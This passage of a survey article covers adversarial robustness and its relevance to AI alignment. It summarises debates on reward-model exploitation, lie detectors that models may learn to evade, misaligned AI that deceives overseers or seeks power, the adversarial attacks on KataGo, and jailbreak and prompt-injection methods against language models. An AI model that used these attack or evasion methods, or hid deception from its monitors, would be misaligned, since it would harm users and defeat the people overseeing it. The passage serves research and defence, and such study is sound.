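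Developers can also train the main system on the current overseer, correct the overseer, then return the main system to a checkpoint saved before it learned an exploit and train it again. The overseer then only has to avoid being exploited in the same way repeatedly. If the retrained system turns out differently, the difference may reveal an exploit that people had missed.

### Greenblatt's objection

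Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, replied that reinforcement learning from human feedback already works with weak reward models. He meant the version in which people keep rating the main system's new outputs during training. If the main system exploits an error in the reward model, the raters soon see the resulting outputs. Unless the outputs fool them too, the raters mark them down, and the next update corrects the reward model. A weak reward model therefore makes training less sample-efficient, because it requires more human ratings, but it need not leave the main system misaligned. As far as Greenblatt knew, larger models needed fewer ratings, and companies had commercial reasons to reduce the number further. He thought the same reasoning applied to debate and similar methods.

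Gleave agreed that enough rounds of correction would probably produce an accurate reward model, but he thought the number of rounds needed might grow exponentially. Suppose 20 stylistic tricks can each raise a score. Raters would need only 20 corrections if correcting each trick once also fixed every combination of tricks, but about a million if each combination needed its own correction. Gleave also observed that this cycle of correction is a form of adversarial training, which had left models vulnerable at any practical scale.

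Greenblatt answered that the reward model only has to be right about outputs near those the main system currently produces. Each batch of ratings lets the main system improve a little, and the next batch keeps the reward model accurate on the system's new outputs. Gleave accepted that this local accuracy would be enough, since developers release the main system and not the reward model. But he said current reward models lacked even local accuracy. Reward models for language models still gave high scores to some gibberish, which is one reason developers use the penalty for drift.

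Gleave's main example of how the method could fail was long training beyond human level. He expected human feedback to work well when it only had to bring out abilities the base model had already learned from human text. But teaching a model to do a task far better than any person would take many more training steps, and people could not supply fresh ratings fast enough. Developers would then rely on the reward model, and the main system would exploit it between corrections. Greenblatt conceded that training without fresh ratings looked hopeless unless something strongly limited the main system's drift, but he thought developers could easily avoid the problem by collecting more ratings. He also doubted that such long training was necessary. Predicting what people write may require more intelligence than the writers had, so a base model might already have superhuman abilities that light training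 could bring out.

They also disagreed about whether an exploited reward model is dangerous. Greenblatt expected it to make the product less useful, early enough that companies would fix the problem for commercial reasons. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly might create a part of the model that worked against its developers, and that further training might teach that part to hide instead of removing it. Greenblatt saw no reason to expect this. Neither offered an experiment that would settle the point.

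Greenblatt did think robustness mattered for other reasons, but he pointed out that a lack of it can be useful. If a misaligned AI had secretly broken into a server, testers might be able to jailbreak it into admitting this. Gleave agreed that exploitable main systems can have advantages, though he expected capable systems to eventually fix such weaknesses in themselves.

After the two talked in person, Gleave accepted that for ordinary reinforcement learning with repeated human feedback, the problem is one of sample efficiency. At worst, he wrote, training would move from one exploit to another and produce something useless but probably not very dangerous. He also said that lasting damage from brief exploits was not central to his view. He still thought that the number of ratings needed could be very large and might vary greatly between tasks, and that current models might already be getting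 too few.

Greenblatt's argument therefore largely succeeds where people can recognize bad outputs. It is much weaker for scalable oversight, which is meant for work that people cannot judge unaided, because people won't correct the reward model for exploits they don't recognize. Gleave suggested that a helper could answer "I don't know" when an input looked suspicious and pass the question to a more careful oversight procedure. That might be easier than making the helper fully robust, but detecting adversarial examples was also an unsolved problem.

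### FAR.AI's agenda in 2025 and 2026

FAR.AI's current agenda page, *Research*, lists its work on outside attackers under "AI Security & Red-Teaming" and its work on misaligned models under "Deception". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and FAR.AI's red-teaming deals largely with misuse, such as getting past the safeguards that stop models from helping with chemical or biological weapons. In *From Discovery to Deployment*, a January 2026 newsletter, Gleave described scalable oversight as "a major focus" of the organisation's research, alongside this work on misuse. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists robustness, deception and formal safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use.

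The concern about helpers now appears mainly in work on deception. FAR.AI is developing lie detectors that read a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, and it wants to use their output to train models to be honest. This would make the detector a helper that supplies a training signal, the arrangement that Gleave rated most vulnerable in 2023. In *The Deception Problem*, a 2026 newsletter, FAR.AI acknowledges that models can learn to evade the detector, but reports that models stayed honest in a coding experiment when training combined high penalties for detected lies with a strict limit on how far the model could drift from an honest original.

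That limit is the penalty for drift described in the 2023 agenda, now used to protect a different helper. FAR.AI reports in a June 2026 *News* entry that undetected deception fell as models grew, provided that the detector's training data covered the kinds of material the main model was trained on. This condition will be hardest to meet when a model does work that nobody has done before.

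## The view that robustness is peripheral to alignment

Sceptics give three reasons for treating adversarial robustness as peripheral to alignment research. Some regard a jailbreak as misuse, because the model obeys a bad user and its own goals are no worse. Others expect companies to do the work anyway, since their products need it. Still others think a capable system with the wrong goals is much more dangerous than one that can be fooled. These reasons often appear together, but each could be right while the others are wrong. For instance, someone who fears AI-assisted bioterrorism might still leave the work on jailbreaks to companies, and someone who distrusts the companies might still worry more about wrong goals.

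### Jailbreaks as misuse

If alignment is about what a system is trying to do, jailbreak research seems to address a different problem. A jailbroken model does what its user wants and has no plan of its own to harm anyone. Preventing jailbreaks would not show that a model has good goals, because a model secretly working against its developer could also refuse every harmful request.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It groups risks mainly by who has bad intent. In misuse it is the user, such as a hacker who wants help attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment it is the AI, which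 might give answers that it knows are wrong but that its human overseers will accept. Mistakes involve no bad intent. For example, an AI running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

The grouping is practical because misuse and misalignment call for different measures. To prevent misuse, Shah and colleagues would train models to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks, monitor how people use them, limit dangerous capabilities to vetted users, and protect the models from theft. Google DeepMind applies this part of the plan through its Frontier Safety Framework, which has it test models for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards if it finds them. To prevent misalignment, Shah and colleagues would improve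 oversight and work out which situations need it, so that training produces a model that reliably does what its developers want. If that fails, the developer would treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting and monitoring what it does.

Jailbreaks therefore belong under misuse in this scheme, but other robustness problems do not. An AI that gives wrong answers its overseers will accept is exploiting them, which Shah and colleagues class as misalignment. They also warn that training a model on a monitor's verdicts could teach it to hide bad behaviour, the same worry Gleave had about helpers. Prompt injection is harder to place, because the person with bad intent is neither the user nor the AI. Shah and colleagues don't claim that their four areas are mutually exclusive. A misaligned system might, for example, recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own parameters.

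Calling something misuse doesn't make it less dangerous, either. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that success at alignment could make misuse worse, because an AGI that reliably pursues its operators' goals could let a small group dominate everyone else. They argue that a misuse catastrophe requires a fairly well-aligned system, and they think many current alignment techniques plausibly make one more likely. They describe this as a tradeoff rather than an inescapable dilemma, since alignment methods that don't increase the risk of misuse are possible in principle. To reduce the risks, they suggest robustness, methods for controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, and above all good governance.

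If they are right, jailbreaks will matter more as alignment improves. But robustness would stop only some of the people they worry about, because a model that resists every jailbreak still obeys the company that trained it, or whoever has taken control of that company.

### Whether misuse deserves altruists' effort

Ryan Greenblatt, who had challenged Gleave over reward models, agreed that misuse is dangerous but doubted that safety researchers should make it their priority. He took this position in a discussion with Aidan O'Gara, another safety researcher, when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were among the strongest models. His doubts concerned misuse through an API, which lets outsiders query a model that stays on the company's servers. He thought preventing the theft of models was very useful.

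Greenblatt considered four ways API misuse might do enormous harm: cybercrime, mass persuasion, bioterrorism, and unauthorized research into more powerful AI. He expected cybercrime and persuasion to require so many queries that society would notice well before the damage exceeded the equivalent of ten million deaths. Governments could then restrict access to powerful models. Companies could detect unauthorized AI research by checking queries at random.

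Greenblatt was less sure about bioterrorism, and he acknowledged that many people who knew more about it considered it a large risk. But he doubted that AI assistance would make an attack that killed more than 100 million people much more likely. The attackers would still have to get the laboratory work right, and there might be few competent people who wanted to kill on that scale. A developer could also leave the relevant biology out of the training data. He thought monitoring and bans could contain most misuse even if models remained as easy to trick as they were then, but he would have doubted that robustness was a priority even without that argument.

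In his argument about cybercrime, he assumes that models mainly make ordinary hacking cheaper. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so cheaper labour does great damage only if criminals use a lot of it. But a model far better than any human hacker might cause a disaster with a handful of queries, in which case society would get no early warning.

O'Gara answered that he had never claimed robustness was the best choice for any particular person. He wanted it to "count" as useful safety research, with a place in courses and research agendas, and thought it should make up no more than 5% or 10% of safety-focused researchers' work. But he expected about 10,000 people to be working on AI safety by the end of the decade, so even 5% would mean 500 people. He worried that the field concentrated on a few topics, mainly scalable oversight and research into the internal workings of models,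 and that these could not absorb so many newcomers.

O'Gara also pointed out that if catastrophes are hard to cause, that should reduce the fear of rogue AI as well as of terrorists. Greenblatt partly agreed but thought the difficulty reduced the danger from rogue AI by less than O'Gara supposed.

Greenblatt and O'Gara were mostly answering different questions. Greenblatt asked where one more researcher would do the most good, while O'Gara asked what a large field should include. Greenblatt agreed that making both models and their monitors harder to fool would help considerably. O'Gara conceded that his case depended on the most dangerous models staying behind APIs, because anyone who can download a model can retrain it to stop refusing.

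### Companies have their own reasons to do the work

Companies have a commercial reason to make their products robust. For example, a company that sells self-driving cars has to deal with snow, and one that sells an email assistant has to stop strangers from taking it over. Greenblatt thought that substantial harm from misuse would also be a huge threat to AI companies' commercial success. If companies will pay for robustness anyway, researchers who want to make a difference should look for problems that nobody has a commercial reason to solve.

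The ranking that comes closest to this argument is in Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). He gave ten areas of AI research scores out of 10 for how much new work in them would help prevent risks at least as serious as human extinction, how much a researcher would learn from them, and how neglected they were. He described all the scores as entirely subjective.

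| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Side-effect minimization | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
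| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The first row covers any departure from the training conditions, whether or not anyone intended it to cause trouble. It is broader than adversarial robustness, which Critch did not score separately.

Critch gave two reasons for the low helpfulness score. He expected progress on robustness mostly to help companies put more AI into use sooner. He also thought that researchers in the area seldom reflected deeply on society and human values, and so failed to see the consequences of the technologies they were helping to build. He explained the neglect scores separately, by pointing to commercial incentives. Companies need robust systems to sell products, so he did not expect the area ever to lack researchers.

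Rohin Shah, the first author of Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, merged these judgements when he summarized the ranking for an alignment research newsletter. He wrote that robustness and preference learning rank lowest mainly because companies already have a strong incentive to build systems that are robust and understand what people want. That is a reasonable guess at the worldview behind the scores, but it leaves out the claim that robustness research speeds up deployment. Someone could accept that companies will do this research and still think it makes the world safer.

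Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, questioned the claim about deployment. If a company will release a delivery robot once it completes 99.9% of its trips safely, better robustness research brings the release forward but doesn't make the released robot safer. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities. For example, if a company waits until a robot's safety and speed scores add up to 10, a robot with a safety score of 6 needs a speed score of 4. If research raises the safety score to 7, the company can release the robot with a speed score of 3, and the released robots are safer than they would have been without the research.

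Critch replied that reliability matters so much in decisions about real-world technology that he would treat it as the only factor. Neither he nor Christiano offered evidence about how companies decide. Critch's assumption seems to fit aircraft, which must pass fixed safety tests, better than chatbots, which companies have released with known weaknesses.

Christiano also saw a closer connection between robustness and alignment. Developers can test a system only before they release it, but they need to know whether it will keep behaving well afterwards. He regarded this as basically the goal of research on out-of-distribution robustness. He added that many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognized as bad if they had seen it in training. On that view, progress on robustness addresses one of the main difficulties of alignment.

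The ranking is weak support for moving researchers from robustness to alignment. Critch thought that alignment work, like robustness work, was generally unhelpful to existential safety because it would speed up the release of powerful systems and leave less time for international treaties. He was more worried about what happens when many people and many AI systems interact, even if each system does what its own user wants. He thought the areas he scored highly, such as accountability and computational social choice (the study of algorithms for collective decisions), would help society govern AI.

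Shah disagreed with Critch about which risks were larger and was more optimistic about governance. He put the chance of an existentially bad alignment failure at 10% if nobody made a special effort for the sake of the long-term future, and said it was that low largely because of existing incentives.

These incentives are also likely to be weaker for some attacks than for others. A company may lose a customer if a prompt injection empties their inbox, but if a jailbreak helps somebody make a weapon, most of the victims will be people who never bought the product. O'Gara thought AI companies seemed content to sell models that people could get to misbehave, and he wanted stronger legal incentives for them to address this. He warned that they might refuse to pay for expensive monitoring, arguing that nobody holds gun makers liable for murders.

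Extensive research also does not guarantee a solution. Researchers had published thousands of papers on adversarial robustness by the time O'Gara wrote, and he cited an estimate by Nicholas Carlini that about 90% of the published defences were roughly useless. If a problem scores low on neglect, an extra researcher may add little, but the problem may be just as dangerous if nobody solves it.

Critch still saw some value in studying robustness, and rated its educational value 4 out of 10. He gave the example of an AI-related operation that takes place a million times, such as companies putting a system to a new use. To be just 55% sure that none of these operations causes a catastrophe, one has to be about 99.99994% sure that each is safe (0.9999994 to the millionth power is about 0.55). If the operation was safe the first thousand times and conditions have since changed, whether it will stay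 safe is a question of out-of-distribution robustness. He wanted the field to pay more attention to the institutions around AI systems, and he praised a 2018 paper, then cited eight times, by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich on robust AI and robust human organizations.

### Wrong goals and incompetence

Many safety researchers think that wrong goals deserve far more attention than foolish errors, because a very capable system with the wrong goal might resist correction. It could recognize that people would shut it down or change its goal if they understood what it was doing, and it would be able to prevent them. A self-driving car fooled by stickers on a stop sign may cause a crash, but it won't try to stop its owner from fixing the fault.

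This view is usually supported by the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that certain things, such as power and resources, are useful for almost any goal. A system that wants to prove theorems and a system that wants to make money would both benefit from having more computers and being impossible to switch off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard this as a credible argument that misaligned AGI might try to disempower humanity, though they don't consider it established.

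Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss an objection by the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, who argued in 2024 that extreme power generally does no more for a goal than a moderate amount, and that getting it has downsides, so a system might do better by working on the goal directly. They answer that the downsides of disempowering humanity might be very small for a sufficiently superior AI. They add that some goals have no natural stopping point. Having fun tonight takes only modest resources, but more resources can always help to maximize pleasure. An AI that does many things at once could also work on its goal directly while gathering power, much as people drink water to stay alive but also look after their health in less urgent ways.

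Shah and colleagues consider severe harm from AI mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They note that ordinary safety engineering has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. Developers can test a system, release it in stages, keep it away from decisions with extreme stakes, and put a separate check on its actions. The paper therefore leaves mistakes out of its scope.

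The argument about incompetence applies to mistakes that nobody is trying to cause. An attacker can search for the one input in a billion that makes a grid controller fail, then send it on the coldest night of the year to every power company that uses the same model. The controller is merely incompetent, but the attacker plans the failure. This would count as misuse, so dismissing such attacks also requires one of the other arguments.

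Gleave and his colleagues at FAR.AI replied differently. They agreed that AI systems were unlikely to cause a catastrophe directly just because somebody had fooled them. They worried instead that a main system could become misaligned by exploiting its helper, or that a misaligned AI could trick the well-aligned one meant to keep it in check.

In both cases the catastrophe comes from a capable system with the wrong goals, as the sceptics expect, but a second, vulnerable system let that system acquire those goals or act on them. How much a vulnerability matters therefore depends on what could exploit it. The wrong-goals argument shows that the misread stop sign is not itself the danger, but it doesn't show that robustness is irrelevant to preventing the danger.

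### Turner's case against robust grading

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, went further in a series of essays in 2022. He agreed that researchers were unlikely to build an overseer that could withstand a determined search for its errors. But he argued that alignment seems to need one only because researchers have been thinking about the wrong kind of AI.

His criticism concerned an AI whose main or only aim is to get a high score from a grader, a procedure that evaluates plans. The grader might be a model of a wise person who estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. The AI does not value the diamonds themselves, so if some plan would manipulate the simulated person into giving an enormous score, the AI has an incentive to find it. The grader must therefore correctly judge every plan the AI could think of, or at least never give a bad one the top score.

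The difficulty grows with the number of plans. Suppose someone compares three equally good research projects, and the estimate for each is wrong by a random amount, typically about 1 point (a standard deviation of 1). The project that looks best will on average look about 0.85 points better than it is. With a million equally good plans, the average exaggeration is about 4.9 points. This effect, called the optimizer's curse, grows slowly when errors are random and independent, as they are here. A grader for an advanced AI could make much larger errors, because a plan might include a message designed to deceive the grader.

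Turner illustrated the alternative with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, but a clever enough boy would then look for ways to impress her without studying, and she would have to see through them all. If she instead got him to care about working hard, he would have no reason to look for ways to deceive her or himself about whether he was working.

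Turner thought of values as many separate influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. A person who values candy might reach for it when he sees it, plan a trip to the shop when he is hungry, and salivate when he hears the word. If he stopped salivating at the word, he would still value candy. He uses his values to decide what to do and what to think about next, rather than searching for whatever would stimulate them most, so they don't need to be perfect.

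On this account, an AI that valued diamonds would try to avoid being tricked about them. Suppose it could simulate a hostile superintelligence that might persuade it to adopt a worthless plan. It could foresee that running the simulation would lead to fewer diamonds, so it would instead work on better ways to make them. It might sometimes overrate a plan by accident, but it would not seek out such plans. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, Turner called robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

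### Answers to Turner

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that Turner's account hides the conflict by leaving out the programmer. The AI may end up with a slightly different idea of what a diamond is than the programmer has, and it might then fill warehouses with something that fits its idea but not his. The AI would see this as a clever way to make many diamonds, while to the programmer it would look just like an AI that had found a loophole in a grader. Byrnes also thought that Turner's objections applied mainly to simple graders that never change, and that a grader could learn from its errors and penalize suspicious-looking plans.

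Turner and Byrnes later talked, and Turner attributed much of their apparent disagreement to unclear writing. He explained that he objected to using a grader only when a high score becomes the AI's main goal. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, for example, is using a grader of sorts in a way Turner accepts.

Other critics doubted that values were easier to get right. They argued that a perfect grader is unrealistic, but so is a training process that gives an AI exactly the intended goal, and that it wasn't obvious which would do better when it fell short. One of them compared what happens when each goes badly wrong. An AI with a flawed grader manipulates the grader, while an AI with flawed values fights people for resources to use for its own inhuman purposes. Turner replied that slightly wrong values need not be disastrous,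 just as a person can lose one candy habit and still like candy, but that a slightly wrong grader is disastrous if an AI searches hard enough for its errors.

That reply is convincing for small differences in values, but it gives developers no way to keep the differences small. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider an AI much like the one Turner describes, whose behaviour comes from many competing habits that training has strengthened. They conclude that such an AI could still be dangerous, because it would probably be able to plan and so to see that power is useful. Even if it couldn't plan, training might have strengthened power-seeking habits because they worked.

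Turner proposed giving a diamond-making AI its values by taking a model that had already learned a great deal from data and rewarding it when it collected diamonds. If it is sometimes rewarded for collecting glass, it may learn to value glass as well. Turner accepted that developers might have to reward the AI very carefully in the situations it actually met, until it was smart enough to steer its own training. He considered this far easier than judging every plan an AI could imagine.

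Greenblatt later drew a similar distinction in his answer to Gleave, arguing that a reward model only has to be accurate about the outputs a system currently produces. Both positions greatly reduce the need for robustness but do not remove it. If training regularly leads a system to outputs that its overseer misjudges, the overseer's errors can still shape what the system comes to value.

Greenblatt saw another use for robust reward models. A reward model that never gave a decent score to a catastrophic output could check a finished system's outputs and block the dangerous ones, even if the system had the wrong goals. He thought the benefits of solving adversarial robustness would probably outweigh the drawbacks. Turner's argument doesn't count against this use, because a system with bad values would have its own reasons to get a harmful output past the filter, whether or not anyone had trained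 it to seek high scores.

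## Do more capable models become robust on their own?

Some people expect models to become robust as they become more capable, because a superintelligent system would surely not mistake a panda for a gibbon. Others reply that attackers will get smarter too, and that optical illusions still fool humans. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call both kinds of argument "dubious" and want measurements instead.

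Researchers need to measure whether a system's worst-case performance, when someone searches for its failures, rises as fast as its average performance on ordinary inputs. They also need to measure whether defenders gain on attackers when both get more computing power. The answers could differ, since a model might become harder to fool every year and still take far less computing power to attack than to defend.

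### The attack on KataGo

Go is the setting where capability seems most likely to bring robustness. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, so its training included an opponent trying to win. In theory, an idealized version of this self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

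Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but not read its parameters, and KataGo did not change during the attack. The attacking program began with random parameters and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played an early, weak version of KataGo, then stronger versions as it began to win.

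The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hand-written rule about passing and trained a new attacker, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The new attacker's training used about 14% as much compute as KataGo's.

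| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The margin of error is wide with only fifty games (roughly 58% to 84% for the last row), but more search clearly helped, though it didn't solve the problem.

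The attacker is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo only because KataGo misjudges the ring of stones, often rating its own chance of winning above 99% until a move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the technique from the game records. Without computer help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time, and he also won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

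The 14% of compute went into finding the trick, which people could then use without any compute. Few criminals could afford 14% of the compute used to train a large language model. But a developer's own training process could easily use that much, which matters if training searches for errors in a reward model.

### Three defences that failed

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The old attacker soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, which added about 50% to its training compute, and it won 47% of games against the defended program when that program searched 4,096 positions per move.

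Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) re-examined this defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, after KataGo had received more than twice as much of the new training. The original attacker never won, but training the attacker further brought its win rate back to 92%, with 8% of the compute used for the defence. Another attacker found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did worse against deeper search.

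Their second defence was an arms race in which, over nine rounds, they alternately trained an attacker to find new ways to beat KataGo and trained KataGo against those attacks. The final KataGo beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. The last attacker still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move, although it had used only 26% as much compute as the defender. Tseng and colleagues also trained a fresh attacker with less than 5% of the defender's compute. It won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096, so the arms race had given KataGo some protection against attackers trained with little compute.

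The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small patches, and its developer suspected that this made large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program won two of three games against professionals, but a retrained ring attacker beat it 78% of the time when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. The researchers now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that trains only against itself may never explore such positions.

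These results are strong evidence against the idea that robustness comes automatically with skill, but weaker evidence that deliberate training can't produce it. Defending against any one known attack took little compute, and Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. The obstacle was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much compute as training the defender in their arms race. A novice can learn to avoid the ring from a short explanation, while the programs kept losing to slight variations on it.

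### Model size and adversarial training

Language models can follow explanations, so results from Go may not apply to them. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a study led by FAR.AI, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested two families of language models. The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Most tasks were simple classifications, such as whether an email was spam or a film review was positive.

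Each attack added a short nonsense string to the text. RandomToken tries random tokens (words or pieces of words), GCG uses the gradient to choose ten effective ones, and BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens without the gradient. Howe and colleagues counted only texts that a model had classified correctly before the attack, so that they would not mistake a lack of ability for a lack of robustness.

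Increasing model size did not reliably improve robustness. In classifying film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. In spam detection, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about fifty times smaller. Size made no clear difference in comparing the lengths of two words. Larger Qwen2.5 chat models were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack, but these models had received safety training, which Howe and colleagues think explains the trend.

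Adversarial training worked much more consistently. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to reach the same robustness. Training against GCG also protected models from BEAST. Larger models mostly stayed robust when the nonsense text appeared shortly before the end of the input instead of at the very end, but no model was reliably robust when it appeared at the beginning.

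To compare attack with defence, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needs against the compute spent on adversarial training. On their graph, where each step along an axis multiplies the compute by ten, the points for each model lie near a straight line, which corresponds to

$$A \propto D^{s}$$

Here $D$ is the compute spent on adversarial training, $A$ is the compute an attacker needs per text to succeed 2% of the time, and $s$ is the slope of the line. If $s$ is 1, doubling $D$ doubles $A$, but $s$ was below 1 for every model size. If $s$ were 0.5, doubling $D$ would multiply $A$ by only about 1.4, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would gain an advantage.

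The lines for larger models are more favourable to the defender, though. If this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. That extrapolates far beyond the models tested, which had at most 12 billion parameters, and part of the attacker's extra compute goes to running a larger model. The comparison also understates the defender's position in one respect, because a developer does adversarial training once, while the attacker's compute is for a single text.

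### Time to reason

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers can let it write more of them. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this extra computation made two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more robust without adversarial training for the tasks studied.

In one test, the model received an arithmetic problem along with text that it had been told to ignore, which an attacker controlled and used to try to make the model answer 42. Some attacks filled the text with examples of the wrong behaviour, and others used a second language model that learned from its failed attempts. In many cases, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened with instructions planted on web pages.

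With harmful requests, however, an attacking model that could reword the request succeeded within a few attempts, no matter how long the target reasoned. For instance, it would turn a request for help in hiding a dangerous plan into a general question about online privacy. Zaremba and colleagues blame unclear rules, since answering the new question may not break any policy. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time to think but cannot close its loopholes. The distinction is fair, but people concerned about misuse are also concerned about the loopholes.

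More reasoning also helped against human attackers, but less than it did on arithmetic, where attack success rates fell to near zero. Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. Doubling the attacker's work is useful, but each average is based on only 20 successful prompts.

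In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 12 open models. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 tokens to 16,000, one model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. These tests used fixed sets of attacks, so they cannot show how a model would fare against an attacker who adapted to it.

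The benefit reversed when Wu and colleagues assumed that attackers could read the reasoning. A model might keep a password out of its answer but mention it while working out what to do. If each token has at least a chance $p$ of revealing something harmful, the chance that $L$ tokens reveal it is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, that probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. In the prompt injection test, the share of cases in which one model's reasoning stayed free of malicious content fell from about 90% to below 20%. How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A password that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked, while a planted instruction may do no harm if the model mentions it and then ignores it. Hiding the reasoning helps, but a model that uses tools while it reasons can still do damage before it gives an answer.

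*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (October 2025) proposes that extra reasoning adds more robustness when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. Models already trained on attacked data should therefore benefit most, and they did in the paper's experiments. Differences in model size did not explain this pattern. If the hypothesis is right, longer reasoning increases the benefit of adversarial training but does not replace it.

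### The cost in accuracy

Hendrycks and Woodside noted that adversarial training has usually made image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures. One explanation is that some of a classifier's accuracy on these pictures comes from faint patterns that an attacker can reverse with tiny changes. A robust classifier has to ignore such patterns, so it loses the information in them.

Larger models and more data reduced the loss of accuracy that defended classifiers show on unattacked images, but did not eliminate it. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 classifier with about a billion parameters that labelled 71% of ImageNet photographs correctly under a standard attack and 83.9% without one. Its accuracy without an attack was about seven points below that of the best undefended classifier, which Gleave put at 91.0%.

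The trade-off looks weaker elsewhere. The text classifiers that Howe and colleagues trained on attacked examples usually kept or improved their accuracy on ordinary text, and longer reasoning generally improves a model's ordinary answers too. In Go, strength and robustness don't conflict in principle, because a perfect player would be both the strongest and the hardest to exploit.

Critch's expectation that companies will pay for robustness is more convincing if making models robust reduces their accuracy less. But a robustness method that also improves ordinary performance may speed up AI development, which Hendrycks and Woodside wanted to avoid.

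### Comparing robustness with general capability

Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks, measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks track general capability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

"Safetywashing" compared chat models' general capability with their results on safety benchmarks. It measured capability by giving 26 models 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and putting the scores on a common scale. Principal component analysis found the weighting of the tests that best separated the models, and each model's weighted total became its capability score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. The paper then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are the same, and −100% means that one is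 the reverse of the other. For image classifiers, the paper used accuracy on ImageNet as the capability score.

| Robustness test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Questions that people wrote to fool older models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, paraphrases and other changes to text | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger changes to words | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
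| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote | −42.8% |
| GCG | Optimized strings of nonsense | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
| PGD | Small pixel changes that follow the gradient | −41.8% |

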